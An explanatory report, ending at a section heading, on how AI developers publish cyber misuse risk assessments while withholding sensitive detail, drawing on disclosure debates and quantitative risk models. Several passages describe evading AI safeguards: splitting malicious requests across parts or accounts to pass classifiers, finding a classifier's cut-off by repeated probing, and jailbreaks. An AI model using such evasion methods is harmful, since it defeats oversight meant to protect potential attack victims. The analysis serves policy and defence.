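# Publishing AI cyber misuse risk assessments when some details must be withheld

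## What a cyber misuse risk assessment contains and which parts are sensitive

A cyber misuse risk assessment is an AI developer's judgement of how likely people are to deliberately use its model in cyberattacks, and how much harm that would cause. Developers of the most capable models make these judgements before release and publish part of their reasoning, usually in a system card, the document that accompanies a model and reports its tests and safety decisions. They withhold some of the evidence, which can include working attack code, descriptions of unpatched software flaws, and the tasks they will use to test their next models. Outsiders therefore have to check the judgement against an incomplete record, and how well they can do so depends largely on which parts are missing.

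A recent example is GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI released in November 2026. The announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November), presents it as a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and developing fixes. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the two cyber levels in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties a model's abilities to the protections around it. GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber builds, had reached the same level in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out new attacks on them without human direction.

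OpenAI made some of the supporting evidence public. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and to help develop working exploits (code that turns a flaw into an attack) for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor. OpenAI shared other material more narrowly. It sent 304 critical Linux findings, with proposed patches, to the kernel's maintainers, and gave the model itself to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security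 work. The Firefox figure has outside support because Mozilla classified the flaws and began shipping fixes. For the 948 exploits, the public must rely on OpenAI's account and whatever the maintainers choose to confirm.

### The parts of an assessment

An assessment normally starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they would attack, the steps they would take and the harm they would cause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers build one. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts lay out the steps of an attack, known as the kill chain, usually using public frameworks such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. They state what they assume about the attacker's skill, tools and resources,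 and they write concrete scenarios, often based on precedents such as the NotPetya malware outbreak of 2017. Then they look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers, because help from a model would matter most there.

The assessment then presents evidence of what the model can do. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about malicious use by what it shows: whether a system can do a task, how well it does it, or whether people use it that way in practice. A red team, whose testers play the attacker, needs only one success to show that the system can do a task. Judging how well it does the task requires measuring quality, reliability and cost. Evidence of actual use comes from monitoring and investigations, which miss the people who hide best. A failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because a better prompt or an added tool may bring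 it out.

Much of the evidence on cyber misuse comes from capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden token. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can run whole attacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that capture-the-flag tasks give the model an explicit goal, that solutions to some of them may have been in its training data, and that ranges contain no defenders. Scores can therefore overstate or understate the model's ability.

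Uplift is the extra success, speed or reach an attacker gains from the model over what was available without it. Showing that a model can solve a task does not establish uplift, because a free tool may already solve it. The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial that compares participants who use the model with participants who use search engines or existing tools.

The assessment then describes the safeguards, which include training the model to refuse requests, screening inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and verifying users. Their quality can decide whether a model is released. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on why the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. He said its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful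 requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The six-week delay in the headline is separate and applies to early training of Anthropic's next model, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei's statement gives a conclusion about the safeguards but no figures for the classifiers or the standard.

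The remaining parts of the assessment are an estimate of harm and a decision to release the model, restrict it or hold it. Most developers tie the decision to a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compares this with three alternatives. A limit on training compute is easy to measure but tracks risk poorly. A limit on risk itself, expressed as likelihood or severity, is the most direct option but the hardest to apply reliably. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model contributes to a specific harmful scenario, but realistic scenarios are difficult to define. Capability thresholds became the common choice as a compromise, so a published rating such as Critical is usually a claim about what a model can do, and the expected damage has to be inferred from that by judgement.

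### Expected harm in numbers

In its simplest form that step is a multiplication:

expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Take one kind of criminal group attacking one kind of company. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 24 |
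| Loss per success | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $28.8 million |

The model adds $18.8 million a year in expected harm. Each input less than doubles, but the total nearly triples because the increases multiply (1.5 × 1.6 × 1.2 = 2.88). If safeguards hold the chance of success down to 6%, expected harm falls to $21.6 million. A reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the developer thinks its model is weak or its safeguards are strong. The difference matters because a jailbreak (an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) could quickly raise expected harm back to $28.8 million.

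The formula also doesn't distinguish frequent, moderate losses from rare, very large ones. One attempt a year with a 2.88% chance of causing a $1 billion loss has the same expected value as the 24 medium-sized successes in the table, but few people would regulate or insure the two in the same way. Fuller models show this difference by replacing each single number with a range and simulating many combinations.

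An attacker would gain very little from seeing the number of attempts. The count becomes sensitive when the developer derives it from its own account monitoring, because it then shows how much misuse the developer catches. A group that knows its own attempts are missing from the total can infer that it went undetected.

The chance of success is harmless as a single average. If the developer breaks it down by attack step and type of target, it starts to show attackers where the model helps most and which defences fail most often. Loss per success is the least sensitive of the three, and the developer can often take an average from public material. But a breakdown by named company would be sensitive, because it would rank the targets and show an extortionist what an outage costs each victim. In general, more detailed figures are more dangerous, so a coarse version of almost any input could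 be published.

### Five layers of detail, and the reasons for withholding them

Arguments about whether a developer "published its assessment" tend to run together layers of detail that carry very different risks:

- **Conclusion:** the rating or the decision, such as "Critical" or "$28.8 million a year".
- **Method:** the formula, the kinds of test, the scoring rules, and who did the work.
- **Data sources:** where the inputs came from, for instance incident records, expert interviews, account monitoring or a government partner.
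- **Parameter values:** the inputs and results themselves, such as the 8% in the example or the 48.5% on ExploitGym.
- **Raw items:** exploits, test tasks, working jailbreaks and full records of what the model did.

A public statement can disclose one layer of an assessment and omit others. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and gave transparency as its reason for speaking at that point. It said the conclusion was based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. This tells readers what kinds of data sources were used, but does not let them recompute the judgement.

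Developers have five main reasons for holding detail back, and each covers less than the whole document.

| Reason | What it covers | What a developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to attackers | Raw exploits and unrepaired flaws; parameter values split by step or target | Conclusion, method, totals and averages |
| Spoiled tests | Raw test tasks and their solutions | Scores, number of tasks, scoring rules |
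| Weakened safeguards | Raw jailbreaks; detection cut-offs; the part of the method that describes detection rules | Types of safeguard, overall test results |
| Intelligence sources | Identities behind the data sources; some raw reports | The type of source and how heavily the judgement rests on it |
| Trade secrets | Parts of the method, such as techniques for getting the best performance from a model; some internal data | Enough of the method to interpret a score |

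None of the five gives much reason to withhold the conclusion. A Critical rating does advertise a model to people who want to misuse it, but OpenAI still published Critical ratings twice in three months.

Exploit details often benefit attackers only for a limited time. Once a software maker has repaired a flaw and users have installed the fix, the exploit loses most of its value, so the benefit to attackers justifies delaying publication better than it justifies withholding details permanently. Publishing test tasks can make them less useful later, because if solutions get into training data, later models score well without being more capable. The Frontier Model Forum counts this contamination among the main reliability problems of cyber benchmarks. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony by the Forum's executive director to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives,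 reports that many public cyber benchmarks are approaching saturation, the point at which most models score too high for the results to separate them. This has probably increased the pressure to keep tasks private.

Deciding how much to publish about safeguards is harder. The Frontier Model Forum describes how attackers already get past classifiers by splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking parts or spreading it over several accounts. If a developer published a classifier's cut-off, attackers would learn how small to make those parts. Outsiders need more than a safeguard's name to judge it, but an overall figure for how often testers defeated it, and after how much effort, reveals far less than the inputs that worked.

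Developers often receive intelligence about real attackers on the condition that they keep it confidential. The Forum runs a private channel where its members share information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets firms share with each other, and on when sensitive information they volunteer to a government agency might become public. Some caution at this layer therefore comes from legal uncertainty and has little to do with attackers.

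Of the five reasons for withholding details, only trade secrecy protects the company. Goldstein and Sastry, one of whom worked at OpenAI, note that outside red-teamers often have to sign nondisclosure agreements to protect the developer's intellectual property. They want research on whether these agreements deter testers from speaking up when a developer mischaracterises their results. Readers of a public assessment usually cannot tell which of the five reasons led to a gap unless the developer labels its redactions (text removed from the public version but kept in the full one).

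### Where developers agree and where practice is unsettled

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report is its member firms' own account of what they agree on, based on discussions among their experts. The Forum finds that cyber thresholds converge on two ideas: a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks without human intervention. The thresholds, shortened here, use similar wording.

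| Developer | Cyber threshold in the February 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material uplift, beyond public tools, that enables a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
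| Meta | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network; automated exploitation of critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage through fraud |
| Microsoft | Four levels; at Critical, a low-skilled person can exploit major flaws, or a well-resourced expert gains novel strategies against hardened targets |
| OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. Critical: builds exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |

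Most of these thresholds mention automation, and five of the six refer to finding or exploiting previously unknown flaws (zero-days). The companies agree less about non-experts than the Forum's summary suggests. In the quoted wording, only Amazon and Microsoft mention the attacker's skill, and Amazon describes one with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations. Only Google DeepMind states its threshold in terms of expected harm, the quantity in the formula above.

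The firms agree more on the components of threat modelling than on how to practise it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that "several" of them have built it into their risk management. The PDF edition of the report says companies "should" set out clear kill chains, while the web page says they "often" do.

The report acknowledges several unresolved questions. Thresholds use terms such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, with no shared definition of how much that is. Two developers could therefore look at the same result, such as the rise from 5% to 8% in the worked example, and reach opposite decisions while each following its own rules. There is also no agreement on what makes a target "hardened" or its protection "state of the art". Apart from Microsoft's Critical level, frameworks contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers such as state-backed groups, although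 these may be able to do the most damage. Frameworks also leave open whether to count the combined harm from many novices or the harm from a single large-scale attack, the two cases that both came to $28.8 million. Secrecy explains almost none of these gaps. For example, "significant" remains undefined because the firms have not agreed on a definition, and publishing one would not help an attacker.

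Evidence standards are equally loose. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base their decision on several evaluations together, but it does not know which combination is enough. It lists abilities that may show a model has crossed a threshold if the model is significantly better at them than other available resources: planning attacks, discovering zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. Scores are also hard to compare between developers, because each equips its model with different tools and prompts before testing. How test performance relates to risk is also an open question, so there is no agreed way to convert a published score, such as 48.5% on ExploitGym, into the chance of success used in the formula.

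## Arguments about publishing security knowledge

AI developers have borrowed heavily from earlier arguments among cryptographers, soldiers, software researchers and virologists over whether to publish dangerous knowledge. The oldest concerns codes. *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article by Kerckhoffs, set requirements for a good military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy can capture it without causing trouble. Only the key, a short value that the users can change, then has to be secret.

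The principle assumes that the enemy will eventually get a copy of a cipher system, because many people handle it, and that a leaked key is far easier to replace than a leaked system. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who knows everything except the key still has almost no chance of guessing it. Under these conditions, publishing the design favours the defender, because outside experts can find its mistakes and attackers gain very little.

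Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a system should be designed to stay secure even if the enemy has a copy of it. A developer could meet that standard and still keep its safeguards private. People often stretch the principle into a rule that everything should be public. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the security researcher Steve Bellovin, who points out that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret".

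The slogan "no security through obscurity", which grew out of the principle, faces a good objection. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, notes that secrecy makes attackers work harder, which is one of the aims of security. It adds that a defence that relies only or mainly on hiding a flaw is brittle, because it weakens as soon as the flaw comes out, and an attacker who finds the flaw can keep quiet and use it later. Secrecy can therefore usefully supplement a sound defence, but it is dangerous to rely on it instead. Outsiders who cannot see the defence cannot tell whether it is sound or depends on secrecy.

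### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security at the White House, tried to explain why cryptographers distrust secrecy while armies depend on it. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. The answers give four cases.

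| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

In Swire's model, disclosure is the better policy in the open source case, secrecy is better in the military case, and the choice hardly matters in the public domain case. The information sharing case is hard because disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders. The 304 critical Linux findings from OpenAI fall into this category, and OpenAI disclosed them only to the kernel's maintainers, who could write the fixes. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, observed that Swire ranks his factors as high or low without attaching numbers. His model can therefore be used to sort clear cases but not to settle close ones.

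Swire attributes the difference between armies and programmers to the number of attacks. He gives the example of a hidden pit that an intruder has an 11 in 12 chance of falling into. This is an excellent defence against someone who gets one try. But if there are twelve paths, one of them safe, and the intruder can retry without penalty, he finds the safe path in 6.5 tries on average and at most twelve. Attackers can likewise probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms repeatedly with little effort and learn each time, so hiding how these systems work adds little protection.

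According to Swire, disclosure also does more good when a system has many users whom the defender cannot contact privately or order to install a fix. An army can do both, so it gains less from disclosure. Swire thought the open source camp too readily assumed that disclosure barely helps attackers, improves the design of defences and spreads good defences to others. If any of these assumptions is wrong, secrecy is more useful than the slogan implies.

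Swire posted his paper to Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers. Dave Aitel, who worked at the security firm Immunity, called it "academic fluff" in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) and said that analogies between physical and computer security do not work at all. His serious point was that someone studying a program controls their own copy and can run it as often as they like, so an attacker is not limited to one careful attempt. Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, answered that he had made the same argument, because his paper attributed the difference between physical and computer security to the number of attacks, what attackers learn from each, and how well they communicate. He later added that attackers sometimes cannot repeat an attack, for instance when the software runs on a machine they cannot access continuously.

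Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, treated software that attackers cannot examine on their own machines as a small exception, limited mainly to web applications. It is now the normal case for AI, because most of the strongest models run on the developer's own servers, where an attacker has to send requests through an account that the developer can watch and close. Secrecy about safeguards can therefore work better for these models than it did for the boxed software of 2004. Aitel's description still fits open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and examine. Aitel also complained that Swire offered no test of his claims and never defined what makes secrecy "effective", and that criticism still stands.

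The two also disagreed about how quickly people find flaws. If attackers found every flaw almost at once, publishing it would not help them. Programmers had told Swire that finding new flaws took hard work and expertise, so he expected some to stay hidden for a while. Aitel replied that it could not be that hard, because flaw-finders earned somewhere between a gas-station attendant and a first-year lawyer. The 588 previously unknown Linux flaws that OpenAI reported in November 2026 support Swire's view of the past, since human researchers had missed them in some of the most closely studied code in the world. But they weaken his argument for the future, because anyone with a comparable model can repeat the search.

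### Evidence from software flaws

Software is the field where people have gathered data on this argument. Supporters of full disclosure want to publish a flaw to everyone immediately. They argue that users can then protect themselves and that public embarrassment will push software makers (vendors) to fix the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Supporters of this approach worry that attackers could otherwise learn about a flaw before users can fix it.

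Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested the first camp's claim about pressure in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. They used records from CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a security information site, to compare how long vendors took to release a patch with and without public disclosure. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch on any given day, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, open source vendors were quicker than others, and all vendors were slower when the report had not come through CERT/CC. A journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, appeared in 2010.

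This evidence is over twenty years old and observational, since nobody assigned flaws to disclosure at random. A finder may go public because a vendor is slow, or stay quiet because a flaw is hard to fix, and either would distort a simple comparison. The 29-day figure therefore depends on how well the statistical adjustments account for differences between the two groups of flaws. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-examines software data, plotted the team's 2001–2003 records as survival curves, which show the share of flaws still unpatched over time, and compared the plot with the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors.

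A faster patch also does not mean fewer attacks. Kenna Security, which sold vulnerability management tools, and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, they found that exploit code published before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies hurry to fix the problem. Because the sample contains only exploited flaws, it cannot show how often early publication does no harm. The findings are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues, who studied how vendors write patches after news of a flaw, while Kenna and Cyentia studied how companies that run the software respond to working attack code. Together, the two studies support announcing that a flaw exists, with a deadline, while holding back the exploit until users can protect themselves.

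The argument that publication pressures vendors to act applies awkwardly to an AI developer's own assessment. A jailbreak published by outsiders puts the developer in the vendor's position and gives it a reason to act, but a developer writing its own assessment decides how much pressure it will face.

### Information hazards and the H5N1 papers

The arguments so far assume that someone can write a patch. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) considers the risks of spreading true information more generally. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, starts from the common presumption in favour of knowledge and truth. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He thinks people overlook these hazards because they are subtler than physical threats.

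His typology separates hazards by what the information contains. *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes data hazards as coming from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards as coming from a general idea, even without the details. It describes attention hazards as coming from drawing attention to something potent that is already public. In a cyber assessment, a working exploit is a data hazard, a description of a new type of attack is an idea hazard, and a Critical rating is at most an attention hazard.

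The problem with the concept is that it covers only the harms of disclosure. Almost any fact could help somebody do harm, so a developer who wants to hide something can nearly always call it hazardous. But meeting the definition does not justify withholding a fact, because the benefits of publishing it may outweigh the risk. The definition also provides no test for when disclosure favours defenders, so anyone who invokes it still has to explain who would be harmed, how, and what defenders would lose if the information were withheld.

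A similar dispute broke out in 2011 over research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use in place of humans. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. Many flu researchers objected that laboratories tracking the virus needed to know which mutations to look for. Other scientists thought the experiments should never have been done.

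In January 2012 the researchers voluntarily paused this line of work, and the pause ended up lasting a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. The board then read revised manuscripts and changed its mind in March, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The redaction plan had depended on a way to give the complete text to scientists and health officials with good reason to see it. Nobody set one up in time, so redaction would have kept the details from defenders as well as attackers.

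### GPT-2 and the balance for AI research

The first large dispute of this kind in AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the trained weights (the numbers that make up the model) of its larger versions. OpenAI feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called its plan to release the model in stages "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security.

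Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 also borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When he later published his team's model in full, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this made openness more important, so that researchers could study the threat. A University of Washington team gave similar reasons for releasing the code for Grover, a model it had designed to write fake news. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the usual wait of about a month before software flaws are disclosed. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019.

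Most of this account comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford. They thought both sides had drawn too heavily on software. They started from the premise that a publication can help attackers and defenders at once, so its effect on each has to be compared.

To judge how much a publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider "counterfactual possession", which is whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers. Then they ask whether attackers could use it. A paper may contain everything an attack needs, or the attack may also require money and further skills. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the Goldilocks zone, and it changes with what is published.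 Exploit code can extend it down to near-beginners. A scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that were close to finding it themselves, while trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many extra people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how much effort it takes to spread. Software defenders are well placed on these three because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, even if it is not published.

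Publishing security knowledge helps defenders less in other fields than in computer security. Some threats are hard to defend against even when they are well understood. There is no vaccine for HIV, for example, and a drone can approach an oil facility from any direction. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He said the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys in that building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Uranium enrichment is the extreme case, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

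Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI misuse is more like the lock case than the software case, because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals had used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does for software flaws.

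There are two common objections to restraint. The first is that another group will soon publish the same thing, which is roughly what the Brown students set out to prove. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a researcher should ask which decision the whole field ought to follow, because everyone can use this excuse, and then nobody holds back. That rule works for a community, but it is less helpful to a single developer that knows its rivals will not follow it. The second objection is that the most dangerous attackers, such as state agencies, can do the research themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider all attackers, because many have far less talent and computing power than a state.

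Their own framework supports a harder objection when the misuse is hacking, because a model that finds software flaws is used against the one kind of system they describe as easy to repair. The balance for hacking should therefore be closer to the software case, provided maintainers can patch flaws as fast as models find them. Their pessimism still applies to fraud and impersonation. They also set aside every benefit of openness except security, and they mention the accountability of laboratories as one of the benefits they exclude. That is a large omission for a risk assessment, because people read an assessment mostly to judge whether the developer decided well, while they read a paper on a new attack to learn about the attack.

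### When the developer grades itself

The theories above concern how publication affects attackers and defenders, and they assume that whoever decides is trying to reduce harm. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, drops that assumption and treats competition as a separate motive. A firm may keep a trade secret or adopt an open standard because doing so helps it in the market, even if security favors the opposite choice.

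An AI developer may gain by sounding alarmed about its own model. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable, which can attract investors and customers for restricted access, and any strict rules that follow may burden smaller rivals more. Critics raised this suspicion about Anthropic's claims for its Claude Mythos Preview model. A developer may also gain by sounding calm, because reassurance lets it release sooner and keeps regulators away. It can do either without lying, by choosing which tests to report or how hard to work at getting the best performance out of the model. Readers cannot correct for this bias because they do not know whether a developer is exaggerating the risk or playing it down.

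Economists argue that readers should be able to infer a developer's risk from its silence. This does not always hold, but an example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Three developers have models that would add $5 million, $15 million and $40 million a year in expected harm. Each wants to look safe, and any figure it publishes is true. Readers know the three figures but not which belongs to which developer. If all three stay silent, readers assume the average of $20 million for each. The first two look safer if they publish, and readers can then infer that the silent developer has the $40 million model.

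If each developer also has a 50% chance of having a genuine security reason to stay silent, and readers cannot see who has one, the $5 million and $15 million developers are silent half the time and the $40 million developer is always silent. The average harm behind a silence is now (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 + 1 × 40) ÷ 2 = $25 million a year. The worst developer looks $15 million a year safer than it is, because the others sometimes have genuine reasons to say nothing. The example also favors developers by assuming that published figures are true. When developers grade their own tests and withhold the basis for their figures, readers have to take that on trust too.

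Swire wrote in an early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, that a military base does not have to reveal its booby traps, but a software developer often has to reveal a lot about its code before other people will trust it and run it. A risk assessment is more like the code, because it is meant for others to rely on. If the basis for the assessment cannot be made public, someone who does not share the developer's interests has to see it.

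### What this means for the five layers

In *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), David Byrden objected that Swire's original paradox treats disclosure as revealing every detail, which he said nobody recommends. Publishing an assessment shouldn't be treated as all or nothing either, because the balance between disclosing and withholding is different for each of its layers.

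| Layer | What attackers gain | What defenders and outside readers gain | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A hint that some attack is feasible | A warning, and a claim to hold the developer to | Weak |
| Method | Usually little, sometimes a blind spot | The means to criticise or repeat the work | Weak, with exceptions |
| Data sources | Little, unless they identify an informant | A sense of how far to trust the result | Strong only for identities |
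| Parameter values | A guide to weak steps or targets, if finely split | The means to recompute the result | Grows with detail |
| Raw items | Attacks they can use | A fix, if the right people have them | Strong, often for a limited time |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the raw items, such as working exploits and test tasks. A working exploit takes little skill to use, so publishing one widens the Goldilocks zone to include people who could never have written it. The maintainer who can fix the flaw needs to see the exploit but the public does not, so it is better shared privately. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't count against this, because it applies to the design of a defence and not to a list of its current holes. Secrecy also suits test tasks because they lose their value once a model has trained on them. Swire's reasoning about first-time attacks applies here, with the model in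 the place of the attacker.

The case for withholding is much weaker for methods. An attacker learns very little from a formula, a scoring rule or the number of attempts testers made, and outsiders can hardly judge a result without them. Withholding methods also hurts credibility, because a developer that hides its method can bias its conclusion in either direction without outsiders noticing.

One exception is information about detectors, since Shevlane and Dafoe note that knowledge of a detector can help people evade it. The Grover team found that when it used its detector to filter articles Grover had written, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A full description of how a developer spots misuse could likewise help attackers evade detection. Another exception is the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model,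 since prompts and tools that make a model good at hacking in a test will probably do the same for a criminal.

A classifier's cut-off is harder to keep secret than a cryptographic key, because attackers may be able to find it by testing requests. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a secret value. An attacker who could control a request's score and see whether it passed would need only seven tries to find the cut-off to within a point, by halving the range each time. Real attackers have less control than that, and the developer can close their accounts. Even so, hiding the cut-off does little more than delay them, and the safeguard should still work after they have found it.

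The most difficult exception is a statement of what the tests did not cover. If a developer writes that its testers tried only single accounts, or only requests in English, attackers learn where to look. But reviewers need this information more than almost any other, because without it they will read the result as broader than it is. One possible compromise, based on software practice, is for the developer to tell an outside reviewer about the gap at once, set a deadline for closing it, and publish the limitation at the deadline, whether or not the fix is ready.

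## Published models that put numbers on cyber risk

Published cyber ratings usually measure only what a model can do. In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, led two papers that aimed to use those capabilities to estimate yearly damage in dollars, and to show the calculations. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) described a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

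These risk models are meant to support claims such as "if an AI model scores above X on a benchmark, we can be 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion." A regulator could compare such a claim with a limit set in advance. US aviation rules already work this way, requiring that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Numerical predictions are also easier to check than a prediction of "significant" uplift, which is consistent with almost any outcome. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses hardly change, the model needs fixing.

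The team published its exact figures so that experts could pinpoint where they disagreed and improve the estimates together. It did not recommend using those figures for decisions.

### Nine scenarios

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. The team combined types of attacker, target and attack method, then kept those that were realistic, had often happened before, and seemed likely to benefit from AI. It graded attackers on RAND's scale of operational capacity, which runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list.

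| Attacker | Attack | Estimated risk with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud against small and medium-sized firms | Higher (largest rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Phishing to steal passwords and sell them to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a financial or internet company's servers with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm | Higher |
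| OC3 | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity utility | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major multi-state electricity utility | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons and aerospace contractor | Lower |

Because the team selected scenarios where it expected AI to help, the seven rises out of nine are weak evidence of what share of all cybercrime AI makes worse. The scenarios also don't add up to a total, since the team had to narrow each one to estimate it. The team acknowledges that a developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know the effect on cyber risk as a whole.

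The second step is to model each scenario using four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. This is the simple formula for expected harm, with the number of attempts split into the first two quantities to distinguish new attackers from existing attackers who make more attempts.

The team broke the chance of success down further, using the 14 "tactics" in MITRE ATT&CK. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. They included a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Experts then estimated the chance of succeeding at each tactic given success at the one before, and multiplying these gives the chance that the whole attack works. If an attacker can try two independent methods, with chances of 40% and 30%, and needs only one to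 work, the combined chance is 0.4 + 0.3 − (0.4 × 0.3) = 58%.

The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each depend on the quantities that feed into it. The network treats every tactic as either a success or a failure, so it can't represent cases where an intruder gets in but leaves traces that later help the defenders.

### The baseline without AI

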